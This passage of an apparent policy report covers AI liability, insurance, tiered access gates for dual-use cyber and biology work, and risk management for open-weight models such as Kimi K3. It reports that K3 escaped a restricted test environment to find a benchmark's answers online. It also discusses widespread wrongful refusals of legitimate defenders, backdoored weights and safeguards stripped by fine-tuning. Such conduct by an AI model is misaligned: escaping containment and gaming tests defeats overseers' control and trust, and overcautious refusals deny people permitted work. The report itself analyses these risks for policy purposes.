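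Liability can also make developers less willing to look for problems. A company that tests for a dangerous capability and finds one has created evidence that a victim could use against it. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying because society depends on developers to discover and disclose the risks of their own models, and calls liability on its own "in certain respects perverse". The proposed remedy is regulation before release, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate their models properly. This would also help deployers, who already receive too little information about the models they take over.

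Deployers choose what a model is for and who can use it. The hospital can test far better than the developer whether summaries leave out allergies, and would have a strong reason to do so if it had to compensate patients. If Tsoy's model is right, some of this pressure also reaches the developer of a hosted model through the fee. If Laufer and colleagues' model is closer to the truth, the developer may instead leave the work to the hospital.

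Some deployers are also too poor for liability to affect them much. Trout (2025) discusses this problem, which lawyers call being judgment-proof, in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. For example, a start-up with $5 million in assets might have a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but the start-up can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $50,000. It has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention, and its victims would recover at most 1 percent of their losses.

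Open-weight developers reasonably object to liability for downstream harm because they cannot control copies of their models. Making them pay for everything that strangers do could end the publication of models that outside researchers need for safety work and that small companies use to avoid depending on a few large companies. Ramakrishnan recognises both benefits.

The developer controls the decision to publish a model and knows beforehand that it cannot undo publication. It can test the model, try to remove its safeguards as an attacker would, and delay or cancel the release if the results are bad. Courts could examine those choices under negligence law without expecting the developer to supervise every later user. A developer that published a model without testing its hacking abilities might have been careless when it published, even if the first serious attack came two years later.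 One that tested thoroughly and found little danger would have a good defence.

Proving that the publication caused the harm would often be harder. Each developer can make the marginal-risk argument that the attacker would have used another model. This may be true of each developer, but the victim would then recover nothing from any of them. Marginal risk helps in deciding whether a release was reasonable, but it can leave nobody responsible for harm that several releases made possible. Investigators also often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

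Shared liability would divide responsibility according to what each party could have prevented. If the hospital turned off the model's written reasoning to save time and the summaries began to omit allergies, the hospital should probably pay. If the file the developer signed contained a backdoor, the developer is a better candidate to pay, since no reasonable test by the hospital would have found it. Many cases will be less clear, and a court would need good records from both parties to decide them.

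Sharing liability makes little difference to incentives when the parties can shift the cost back through a fee, as Tsoy's last result shows. It matters more when one party cannot pay, or when there is no fee because the weights are free. Even where sharing liability doesn't change behaviour, it gives an injured patient a second party to claim from.

### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurance can pay claims that a company could not pay itself. It also creates moral hazard, which means the company takes less care because the insurer will cover the loss. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers do enough to counter this. They can charge riskier customers more, make customers bear part of each loss, inspect safety practices, and refuse cover or payment to those who break the conditions. Trout expects the most benefit for catastrophic accidents that injure outsiders.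 When a product harms its buyers, the company already has a reason to improve it because it wants to keep their business.

However, insurers may attract too many high-risk customers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* rates the risk of this problem, called adverse selection, as high for AI agents because insurers have trouble telling careful deployers from careless ones. Two voice agents that give financial advice can look the same on a questionnaire, even if only one has good filters and human oversight.

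The report cites an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' models. The models were of similar ability and age, but the results varied dramatically, which the report attributes largely to differences in safeguards. An insurer that ran tests like this could offer careful deployers a price they would accept. It would have to repeat the tests during the policy, because a customer can change its model or settings at any time.

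The opposite pattern is also plausible. A cautious hospital might both install good filters and buy plenty of insurance, as careful customers do in some of the insurance markets discussed earlier. The start-up with $5 million has little to protect and may buy no liability cover unless a customer or the law requires it. The insured deployers would then be safer than average, and the most dangerous ones would be uninsured.

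There seem to be no public claims data that could show which pattern is more common. One reason is that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in older policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Insurers can hardly compare careful and careless AI users if they don't know which of their customers use AI.

Many insurers are now removing this cover. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy terms for them. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed their own exclusions, and US regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such filings. Some specialist insurers sell AI policies with limits of up to $50 million, but these are expensive and often narrow.

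*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that even these policies exclude losses that start in the underlying model. Three providers account for more than 80 percent of business use, so one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. The exclusion makes sense for insurers, but it would leave the hospital uninsured against a hidden fault in the model, which it can hardly test for. The hospital could still insure itself against setting up a filter badly, which it can largely prevent. After an accident, the hospital and its insurer might also disagree about which of the two caused it.

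According to the report, insurers will also struggle with criminal misuse, because they cannot inspect an attacker or charge a higher premium for reckless behaviour. A company's cyber policy might pay for the damage after the man's attack, but it would not have deterred him. Insurance is therefore better suited to handover than to displacement. The report's lead author, who also wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The company maintains a safety standard for AI agents and would gain from a larger insurance market.

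### Pools for risks that nobody wants

Other markets have ways to cover customers or hazards that no insurer wants. Many US states, for example, have assigned-risk plans for drivers who cannot buy car insurance in the ordinary way. Each insurer must accept a share of these drivers, usually in proportion to its business in the state. The plans make victims of bad drivers more likely to receive compensation, but safer drivers may pay part of the cost if the assigned drivers' premiums do not cover the claims.

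The US nuclear industry pools the cost of very large accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for damage beyond that. After a $2 billion accident, insurers would pay $500 million and the industry would share the other $1.5 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

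After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators also set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share incident data. A mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, supported this work and gave discounts to operators that did well. Serious incidents fell sharply afterwards, though better technology and government regulation may also have contributed. US government support for terrorism insurance after 2001 is a less encouraging example. It brought insurers back into the market, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls it a straight subsidy and cites evidence that it created moral hazard.

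Trout recommends something similar to the nuclear arrangement for the leading AI developers. The law would require them to insure against catastrophes but not routine losses, and would encourage them to form a mutual or use a specialised insurer. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, because it would then be insuring itself. A mutual with few members could examine each one closely and pay for safety research that no single member would fund.

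Such a pool depends on identifying who creates the risk and charging them for it. That is feasible for nuclear plants, which are few and need a licence, and for large developers that host their own models. It is much harder for open-weight models. An American mutual could not make Z.ai or Moonshot join, and could not inspect people who run private copies. It might still agree to compensate victims of attacks that used those models, but then developers that screen their users would be paying for harm done with models from developers that do not.

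## How can a gate leave fewer doubtful cases behind?

A provider that hosts its model can handle doubtful cases better by getting more evidence about them or by offering something between full access and refusal. Most of these methods reduce wrongful refusals, so fewer legitimate users have to look for another model. Wrongful refusals seem common. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many cyber defenders were experiencing high refusal rates across the leading models. But hardly anyone has tested these methods, so the case for most of them rests on reasoning and a few incidents.

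### Credentials matched to the question

A vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. So might somebody who wants to make a virus harder to stop. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, uses this example to argue that no classifier can settle such cases from the text alone, since users can lie about their purpose. Wybitul proposes a system that works like this:

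1. Experts divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
2. The provider chooses a check for each category. In the biology example, basic knowledge needs no check, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR need proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins need a biosafety certificate.
3. While the model writes an answer, a classifier works out which category the answer belongs to.
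4. If the user lacks the right credential, the system refuses and names the missing check. If the classifier is unsure, the system can allow the answer but keep fuller logs.

The effect depends on where the provider adds the checks. If it adds them only to questions it would otherwise refuse, legitimate users can only gain, because they can either verify themselves or accept the refusal. If it also adds them to questions it used to answer, it lets fewer harmful requests through as well, because attackers would need a credential to split a dangerous request into several innocent-looking ones. But everyone else who asks those questions would also have to verify. Wybitul estimates that a check on every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 percent of queries, and that an identity check costs less than $2 per person. Wybitul proposed the system but did not test it.

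*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) has since set out more detailed categories for biology, with 542 test prompts written by 15 experts. Of these, 249 cover the most dangerous topics, such as evading the screening of DNA orders, which a model should refuse to explain to general users. Another 149 cover dual-use research methods that verified scientists could ask about, and the other 144 are questions on related biology that a model should always answer. A provider can use the prompts to measure whether its model refuses too much or too little, but not to determine which users to trust.

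Credentials can also reach the wrong people. The security company ThreatDown describes criminal marketplaces that resell access to legitimate models, and Just Security mentions reports that a group of unauthorised users got into Mythos. Providers can make stolen logins less useful. Anthropic requires members of its lowest tier, Defense Access, to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will also require a login method that resists phishing. These rules help less against someone who verifies an account honestly and then rents it out, because the login is genuine.

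Stricter checks also exclude more honest people. Individuals need a paid plan and a physical security key to access OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which is not available in every region. Wybitul suggests manual approval for researchers who cannot get the required certificate in their own country.

### One software flaw, two gates

Suppose a researcher with no employer is reading the code of an open-source image viewer and suspects that a very large picture could make the program overwrite its own memory. She wants to confirm this before reporting it to the volunteers who maintain the program. The table compares a strict yes-or-no gate with a tiered one.

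| Her request | Yes-or-no gate | Tiered gate |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the code handles a picture's size | Answers | Answers |
| Make a picture that crashes the program | Refuses | Answers after she verifies her identity |
| Turn the crash into code that takes over a computer | Refuses | Refuses, because only approved organisations may ask |
| Check that a patch works | Answers, but she has no crashing picture to test it with | Answers, and she can test it |

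With the strict gate, she can report an unconfirmed suspicion, give up, or use an open-weight model instead. A looser yes-or-no gate would allow all four of her requests, but it would also allow the same requests from anyone else.

The tiered gate roughly follows current rules. Anthropic's Defense Access covers confirming flaws and independent research for bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reported flaws). OpenAI's Daybreak Blue would give her fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, though not on the company's newest models. She may not need a higher tier that covers writing exploits, since a reproducible crash is often enough for a useful report. If the maintainers doubted that the crash was dangerous, they could ask an approved testing firm to investigate.

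Approval can be fairly quick. Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* describes how Anthropic's safeguards blocked a request and the company approved an application a few days later. Anthropic warns, however, that its safeguards may still block some permitted work after approval.

A criminal with a valid passport could follow the same route and get the same picture that causes the crash. That could matter because some proofs of concept are nearly working attacks. The tiered gate therefore wrongly refuses fewer requests but lets some harmful ones through. However, the provider has the criminal's name and a record of his requests, and it can close his account. None of this would be possible if he used a private copy of an open-weight model.

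### How much harm can a middle tier allow?

A middle tier that admits some malicious people can still reduce total harm if they would have done more harm elsewhere. In the earlier example, a gate refused 80 malicious people and 990 legitimate ones. If half of the malicious people move to a substitute and do 6 units of harm each, the average is 3 units per malicious person refused. A middle tier that admitted everyone the gate refused would therefore reduce harm if malicious users did less than 3 units each, on average, before the provider caught them. More generally, their average harm in the middle tier must be below d × h2, where d is the share who would move to a substitute and h2 is the harm each would do with it.

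If the malicious users did 4 units of harm each, the middle tier would lead to 320 units instead of 240. It could still be worthwhile if the 990 legitimate people gained an average of at least 0.08 units each. This calculation assumes that malicious users give up the substitute once they have the middle tier. Those who use both could do more harm than before.

If nobody else offers the capability, people have no substitute, so d × h2 is zero and any harm in the middle tier is additional. This weakens a provider's case for a middle tier.

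Providers can keep the harm low by limiting what the tier produces. Anthropic, for example, gives customers suggested patches without letting them prompt Mythos. It also gives applicants for its higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of the application. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that policies might compare how often people make a request for attack and for defence. It predicts that tiers that depend on verification will improve the balance but not eliminate the risk.

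Letting a model give partial answers is a poor replacement for a designed tier. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three versions of Claude Opus refused every dual-use biology prompt, while DeepSeek R1 never refused outright but sometimes answered only in part. Of 540 partial answers from models that often gave them, only 175 had a tag for a safety-related reason. Many of the others may just have been incomplete, and an incomplete answer can leave out a safety warning as easily as a dangerous step.

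### Appeals and new evidence

An appeal can correct a wrongful refusal before the person gives up or moves to another model. But if it only repeats the original check, it lets in some malicious people along with most of the legitimate ones, like the second gate in the earlier example. Unlimited retries would be worse. If each malicious applicant had an independent 20 percent chance of getting in on each attempt, about 67 of the original 100 would get in within five attempts. Requiring new evidence, such as a maintainer's confirmation that the applicant has reported real flaws, should help honest applicants more than dishonest ones.

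Some refusals result from faults in the verification process. OpenAI acknowledged that a technical error in this process had led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue users, who then had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. In the forum thread *Trusted Access cyber verification error*, users complained of failures that lasted for months, and one reported that the process failed before asking for an ID document. These complaints are anecdotal, so they don't show how common the problem is.

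OpenAI lets some applicants try again after a failed identity check, but its support staff cannot override the result or explain it. An earlier reply in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* was slightly stricter, ruling out both retries and appeals. Anthropic (2026) told a member of its Cyber Verification Program about a form for reporting requests that may have been blocked by mistake. A team reviews the specific block, and the company uses the feedback to refine its safeguards.

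A refusal that gives no reason is hard to appeal, but a detailed reason can help an attacker learn how the check works. *Who Assures the Verifier?* (2026), a study of the European Union's digital identity wallet, recommends short public codes and restricted access to the details. An AI provider could tell an applicant that a document had expired without revealing which pattern in the account raised suspicion.

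Reviewing every blocked request would take too much work. In the earlier classifier example, the provider blocked 50,940 of a million security requests, which would take staff about 4,245 hours to review at five minutes each. The provider could start with verified accounts whose normal work it has repeatedly blocked, since it already has evidence about those users.

### Access arranged before an emergency

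Even Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is too slow during an attack. Hugging Face published an account of the July intrusion into its systems, and OpenAI (2026) announced Hugging Face's admission to trusted access five days later.

A provider could instead check an organisation and its named responders in advance, then leave the extra access switched off until they need it. OpenAI's Daybreak already works partly this way, since an administrator has to enable the access after approval. For API projects, the change takes up to about 15 minutes. During an attack, an approved company could therefore get help within the hour, but a company that applied after the attack began could not rely on this.

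Emergency responders may not need access as broad as penetration testers do. Hugging Face's staff needed a model to read real attack commands, whereas a tester may need it to write new ones. A provider could relax its filters on what responders submit and keep most limits on what the model writes. That would probably prevent many wrongful refusals with little extra risk.

The main danger is that an intruder may already control the responders' computers and logins. If the company switches on emergency access from one of those computers, the intruder may get it too. Responders should use a clean computer and a physical key, and the access should expire after a few days unless the provider renews it.

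Some companies will still prefer to keep sensitive data on their own machines, and Hugging Face's advice to have a local model ready as a backup remains sensible. The Hugging Face case shows that faster access is needed, but no provider seems to have published results from an emergency tier.

### Small organisations and volunteer maintainers

A volunteer who maintains important software may have no employer, business registration or security certificate, but the work is public and a provider can use it as evidence. Anthropic offers free subscriptions to maintainers whose packages have, for example, at least 500 dependent code repositories or 200,000 combined monthly downloads. These subscriptions do not reduce the model's safeguards, but a gate for security work could use similar evidence.

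This would reduce wrongful refusals of people with no institutional affiliation, but it would miss maintainers of small or new projects. A package's popularity also doesn't prove that an honest person controls it. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) reports that attackers slipped credential-stealing code into LiteLLM, a widely used package. A provider would still need to check that the applicant controls the project and protects the account well.

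Small public bodies are expensive to check one by one, and their own security may be weak. An organisation that already works with them can help. In September, OpenAI announced a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, schools and public hospitals. The pilot offers an initial group Daybreak access and training. It is part of a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and support, which OpenAI hopes defenders will use within six months.

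The size of the commitment doesn't show how much safer these bodies will become. Ee and Kraprayoon argue that hospitals and utilities often lack the staff to use a powerful model well. They recommend sending engineers to work with these organizations and turning models into finished tools. A water utility with one IT employee might get 300 reported flaws from its first scan and have time to fix only ten. A tool that ranks the flaws and tests the patches would help it more than another model.

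### Who should choose the recipients?

An outside body could reduce wrongful refusals that result from a developer's commercial interests or limited knowledge. *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, from the US research organisation IAPS, makes part of this case. It argues that developers design their programmes without a full view of the threats, and that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seem less involved. A government can use classified intelligence to work out who needs help most.

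But a government has interests of its own. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that under the June 2026 executive order, voluntary early access puts the US government ahead of any other trusted partner. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that when Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline that month, businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy. A body that answered only to the US government might put American organisations first even when a foreign hospital needed the model more.

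*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* compares three options for who sets access tiers. Developers can set them quickly but without independent checks, while regulators have more authority but are slow and tend to set coarse rules. The paper favors an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, alongside an international standards body that would publish common criteria and the evidence required for each tier.

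An independent body could set the criteria and hear appeals, while the developer handled ordinary applications and kept the power to suspend an account at once. This would make favouritism easier to challenge, but would add cost and probably some delay. It also wouldn't reveal an applicant's intentions unless the body had information the developer lacked. No independent body seems to have chosen recipients for a restricted model yet, so there is no record to show whether one would make fewer mistakes.

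### Ending a window when patches are in place

A defender-first window excludes many legitimate people who will get access later, so ending it at the right time shortens their wait. Under Commey's baseline rates, a window that stayed open until a typical defender had finished would be more likely to succeed than the fixed six-month window discussed earlier. It would also be shorter, averaging 4.8 months, because it would end as soon as the defender finished, even if that was early.

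Waiting for every organisation to finish takes much longer than waiting for most of them. If 100 organisations worked independently at the same rate, the 80th would finish after 7.6 months on average and the last after about 25 months. A developer could therefore end the window when 80 percent of the covered systems had the important patches, and set a latest end date in case progress stalled. It should also reconsider the window if sophisticated attackers found a substitute for the model. The selected defenders would then have lost their head start over those attackers, though the restriction might still hold back less capable ones.

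Security researchers who find a software flaw already commonly give the software's maker time to prepare a patch before they publish the details. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* points out that a defender-first window has the same structure, and cites earlier work that calculates the best delay before disclosure.

The milestone should be the number of fixes users have installed, rather than the number of flaws discovered. Anthropic said in June that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, but that count gives little indication of how many fixes users had installed. Installations are harder to count, and those counting them may have an interest in the result. A security company that benefits from exclusive access has a reason to report slow progress, while a developer may report fast progress because it wants to start selling the model. An outside body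 could check a sample of users' systems.

A target could also encourage defenders to rush patches. Ee and Kraprayoon recall the faulty CrowdStrike update that disrupted airports in 2024. The milestone should therefore count only patches that still work some days after installation. No developer appears to have used such a milestone to decide when a model's restricted period ends, so its advantage over a fixed date remains theoretical.

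### Telling other providers about banned accounts

A person banned by one provider can apply to another that does not know about the ban. If providers shared information about bans, there would be fewer harmful admissions at the second gate, but the result depends on what they share. A second provider that simply copied the first one's refusals would also copy its mistakes.

Suppose instead that the first provider in the earlier example reports only people it has investigated and banned. It correctly reports 40 of the 80 malicious people and wrongly reports 10 of the 990 legitimate ones. If the second provider rejects everyone reported and tests the others as before, it admits 8 malicious people instead of 16, and 882 legitimate people instead of 891. The 10 people reported by mistake can no longer get access from either provider, though the exchange seems good overall.

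The second provider could do less damage by treating a report as a reason to ask for more evidence. The record should include a reason and an expiry date, and a successful appeal should correct it everywhere. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026), a proposal for reusable identity checks, distinguishes between whether a document is valid and whether it is recent enough for a particular service. A document notarised eight months ago can still be valid but too old for a service that requires one from the past six months. Similarly, an old ban might be accurate but irrelevant to a low-risk request. The proposal also advises against a single trust score, because weak proof of identity can be enough when little is at stake.

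Privacy is harder to protect. A shared list of banned people and the reasons for their bans could expose somebody's research or political activity, and a leak could ruin a penetration tester listed by mistake. Providers could exchange coded versions of identity numbers instead of names, but each would still learn that a matching applicant was on the list.

Providers could avoid much of this problem by sharing information about methods and capabilities rather than about people. IAPS's *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a clearing house that passes reports of dangerous capabilities from AI developers to the government agencies and companies that can respond. Providers could also adopt common rules. Marshall and colleagues warn that when models refuse different questions, attackers can combine their answers, and suggest their categories as a shared minimum. Common rules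 would make this harder without a list of names, but a badly drawn rule would cause the same wrongful refusals at every provider that adopted it.

No one seems to have published measurements of how well sharing bans between AI providers works. It would probably catch careless offenders more often than groups that create accounts automatically, especially if providers matched only email addresses. If two hosted providers share a ban, the banned person has one fewer hosted service to try and a stronger reason to download a model, which sharing bans can't prevent.

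## What limits the risk when model weights are published?

Nobody screens the people who download a published model, and its developer cannot take the copies back. The developer therefore has to limit the risk mainly before release, by testing the model, choosing its training data and deciding whether to publish at all. Website operators, cloud companies and governments can later make the model harder to find or run.

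### Testing what others could make of it

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further, so a test of the original version may understate the danger. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers adapted them for biological and cyber misuse to see how capable others could make them, and compared them with other open-weight and closed models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, which people could already download, did about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add new biological capability, but the comparison suggested the addition would be small, and OpenAI published the models.

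This kind of test is worth copying because it measures the model an attacker might end up with. It also matters more for larger models, because Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between a model with and without its safeguards widens with size. But the practice doesn't seem to be common. In the review of 37 open-weight model families described earlier, most followed none of the four recommended approaches to evaluation.

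In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested the version of Kimi K3 that Moonshot hosted. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network, so removing its refusals would have changed those results very little. Further training might still have made it better at hacking.

Even a thorough test can miss a danger. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning quoted by Zhang, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, somebody with more time or better data may still succeed. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hosts that model and can watch for signs of trouble, but a developer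 with the same doubt about an open-weight model has to settle it before publication.

Zhang proposes that before running a test, developers describe the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Suppose two engineers with $5,000 spend a week trying to turn a model into a useful hacking tool, and fail. Their failure is some evidence that opportunistic criminals would fail too, but very little evidence that a state agency with a year to spend would. Without the description, a reader could easily take the result as reassurance about both.

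### Taking hacking out of the training data

A developer can also try to stop a model from learning a dangerous skill. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during this extra training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks that the model practised. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

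Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test built on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that could run an attacker's code. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent, and the released version solved 81 percent.

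The cuts therefore removed 9.5 points, or about a sixth, of K3.1 Pro's 57.2-point improvement in hacking ability. The released model fails twice as often as the version without the cuts, but an attacker with ten flaws like those in the test could still expect working exploits for about eight of them. The comparison is useful because developers seldom publish results for the same model with and without a safety measure.

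One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw draws heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that K3.1 Pro was built from K3, so it already had whatever K3 had learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. It also treats whether data removal can be used against hacking as an open question, because attack and defence overlap so much.

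The evidence from biology is more encouraging. Several experiments greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology by filtering their initial training data. In one, filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when developers remove a whole scientific field, and less well for narrow topics or general behaviors such as refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's researchers found that the filtering they tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Outsiders can't easily work out why such attempts fail, because developers often don't publish enough detail to compare them.

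Tse and colleagues rate data filtering as one of the most durable defences for open weights, because users cannot restore an ability the model never had. They also warn that a filtered model can use dangerous information that someone gives it later. For example, a model that does not know a hazardous laboratory method could still help a user who already has a description of it.

### What eleven days can reveal

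Moonshot hosted K3 for eleven days before publishing its weights, and K3.1 Pro for about twelve. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the K3.1 Pro weights appeared on Hugging Face in early November.

UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 a week after the hosted launch and four days before the weights were due. K3 scored 32 percent on the exploit-writing test ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model most capable of hacking. K3 also got six steps further than GLM-5.2, on average, in the simulated network attack. Readers therefore knew before the weights were released that K3 would improve the hacking tools people could download, and that its safeguards would not hinder its use for hacking.

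But the assessment was narrow. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected cyber tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on the 41 ExploitBench tasks alone. The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, so it was easier to attack than many real ones.

Testing with few attempts can also miss a capability. If K3's true success rate on the whole network attack was 10 percent, ten attempts would produce no successes about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). The testers saw one success, but with slightly worse luck they would have seen none and reported that K3 could not complete the attack.

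A short hosted stage is also likely to miss problems that take time to appear. If a serious fault comes to light on average once in every 30 days of public use, the chance of seeing it within 11 days is 1 − e^(−11/30), or about 31 percent, compared with 86 percent within 60 days. K3 drew scrutiny in August, after its weights were published, because it had escaped from a restricted test environment to find a benchmark's answers online. A longer hosted stage might have revealed this while Moonshot could still respond. Some abilities also appear only in long sessions. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that, over extended work, K3 kept track of an attack and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2.

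Outsiders who can only send requests to a hosted model also cannot test how it would behave after retraining, which is the most important test for open weights. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access to the weights before release, which would make this test possible. A developer could give a few institutes this access under contract, at some risk of a leak.

Moonshot announced both publication dates in advance, and *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that K3's weights arrived as promised. Moonshot may have been willing to postpone if testers had found something worse, but it did not publicly commit to postponing for any particular result. A fixed date helps customers plan, but testers have more influence when publication depends on meeting a condition, provided that failing to meet it delays publication. Tse and colleagues offer GLM-5.3 as an example of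 conditional publication, because Z.ai published those weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Several of them work for Z.ai, so they are not neutral judges of how demanding those evaluations were.

### What deployers need to know

A developer that publishes weights leaves deployers to handle the remaining risks, which they can do only if they know what those risks are. A useful statement of residual risk would therefore cover what the developer tested, what it did not test, which safeguards users can remove, and what new evidence would make it reconsider. The table gives possible entries for an imaginary model, with one result taken from K3.1 Pro.

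| Part of the statement | Example of a useful entry |
|---|---|
| Hazards tested | The model wrote working exploits for 81 percent of recent flaws in three attempts, with the source code and a hint. A version that we retrained for hacking solved 88 percent. |
| Hazards not tested | We did not test for hidden triggers, for harmful biology questions outside English and Chinese, or for omissions in medical summaries. |
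| Removable safeguards | Users can switch off the separate content filter and train away the refusals. We left security material out of the training data, but users can supply it themselves. |
| What would reopen the decision | We will reassess the model if an outside test beats our worst result by 10 points, if new agent software makes it much more capable, or if investigators link it to a serious attack. |

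For the hospital in the earlier example, the list of untested hazards may be the most valuable part. From it, the staff would learn that they need to test the summaries themselves and limit what the model can access in case it has a hidden trigger. They would also learn from the entry on removable safeguards that fine-tuning the model on patient notes could weaken its refusals, even if nobody at the hospital meant any harm.

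Reopening the decision cannot bring back the weights, but it can lead the developer to warn deployers, stop its own hosting of the model, publish a corrected version or hold back the next one. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, the later training, the model's design, its ability to use tools or the form of release changes materially. Moving from hosting a model to publishing its weights changes the form of release, so test results from the hosted stage should not automatically be applied to the published weights.

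The statement should also include how uncertain the estimates are, since nobody knows how long the safeguards will last. Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose whether a model reasons at length before it answers, whether any monitoring covers that reasoning or only the final answer, and what risk remains despite the monitoring.

Deployers often get different information. NVIDIA, which offers K3 through its own service, lists the model's scores for reasoning, coding and understanding images. It notes that K3's original documentation does not disclose the specific data used in the first stage of training. The scores would help the hospital judge whether K3 is capable enough to summarise notes, but not decide which hazards to test for.

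### After the weights are out

OpenAI reverted an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, which was getting more than three million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

Sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and China's ModelScope can still remove a file, require a login or display a warning. Tse and colleagues regard these sites and the companies that run models for others as the main places where anyone can check users or monitor use after publication. Researchers are developing ways to trace a modified model to its original, which a site could use to find altered copies of a model it had restricted. A determined person can defeat these methods, and use restrictions often disappear when people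 upload a modified version. 10a Labs counted thousands of models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, which suggests that sites have not controlled altered copies very closely so far.

Cloud companies have more influence over very large models because few people can run them at home. ITHome's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts the weights of K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed. Even the compressed version would fill the memory of 18 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 processors. Most users will therefore rent the model from companies that can filter requests and close accounts, much as Anthropic does.

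K3's licence requires large companies that host the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Such an agreement could oblige them to monitor for misuse, although Moonshot's reasons for requiring it may be mainly commercial. A cloud company has much less control over a customer who rents bare processors and runs a private copy, since it wouldn't normally see the requests. It has no control over smaller models that run on an ordinary computer.

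Governments can restrict exports of the model or of the processors it needs. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that China proposed rules in October 2026 that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws. It is unclear whether the rules would cover a general coding model that also writes exploits well. If they did, they would have to prevent publication, because a file on a public website is available in every country. The American order of June 2026 could end foreign users' access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic was able to switch the model off.

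Export controls on processors still have some effect after a model's weights are published, because they can make it harder to train the next model or to run a large one. But they can be evaded. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and if it was right, the controls did not stop the company from building one of the most capable open-weight models. Neither kind of export control takes anything away from someone who already has the weights and enough processors.

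### Matching scrutiny to the frontier

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for deciding how much checking an open-weight release needs. Tse and colleagues tie the amount to the model's distance from the closed frontier, meaning the best closed models at the time:

- A model that exceeds the closed frontier should get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
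- A model level with the frontier should go through standard tests that developers share.
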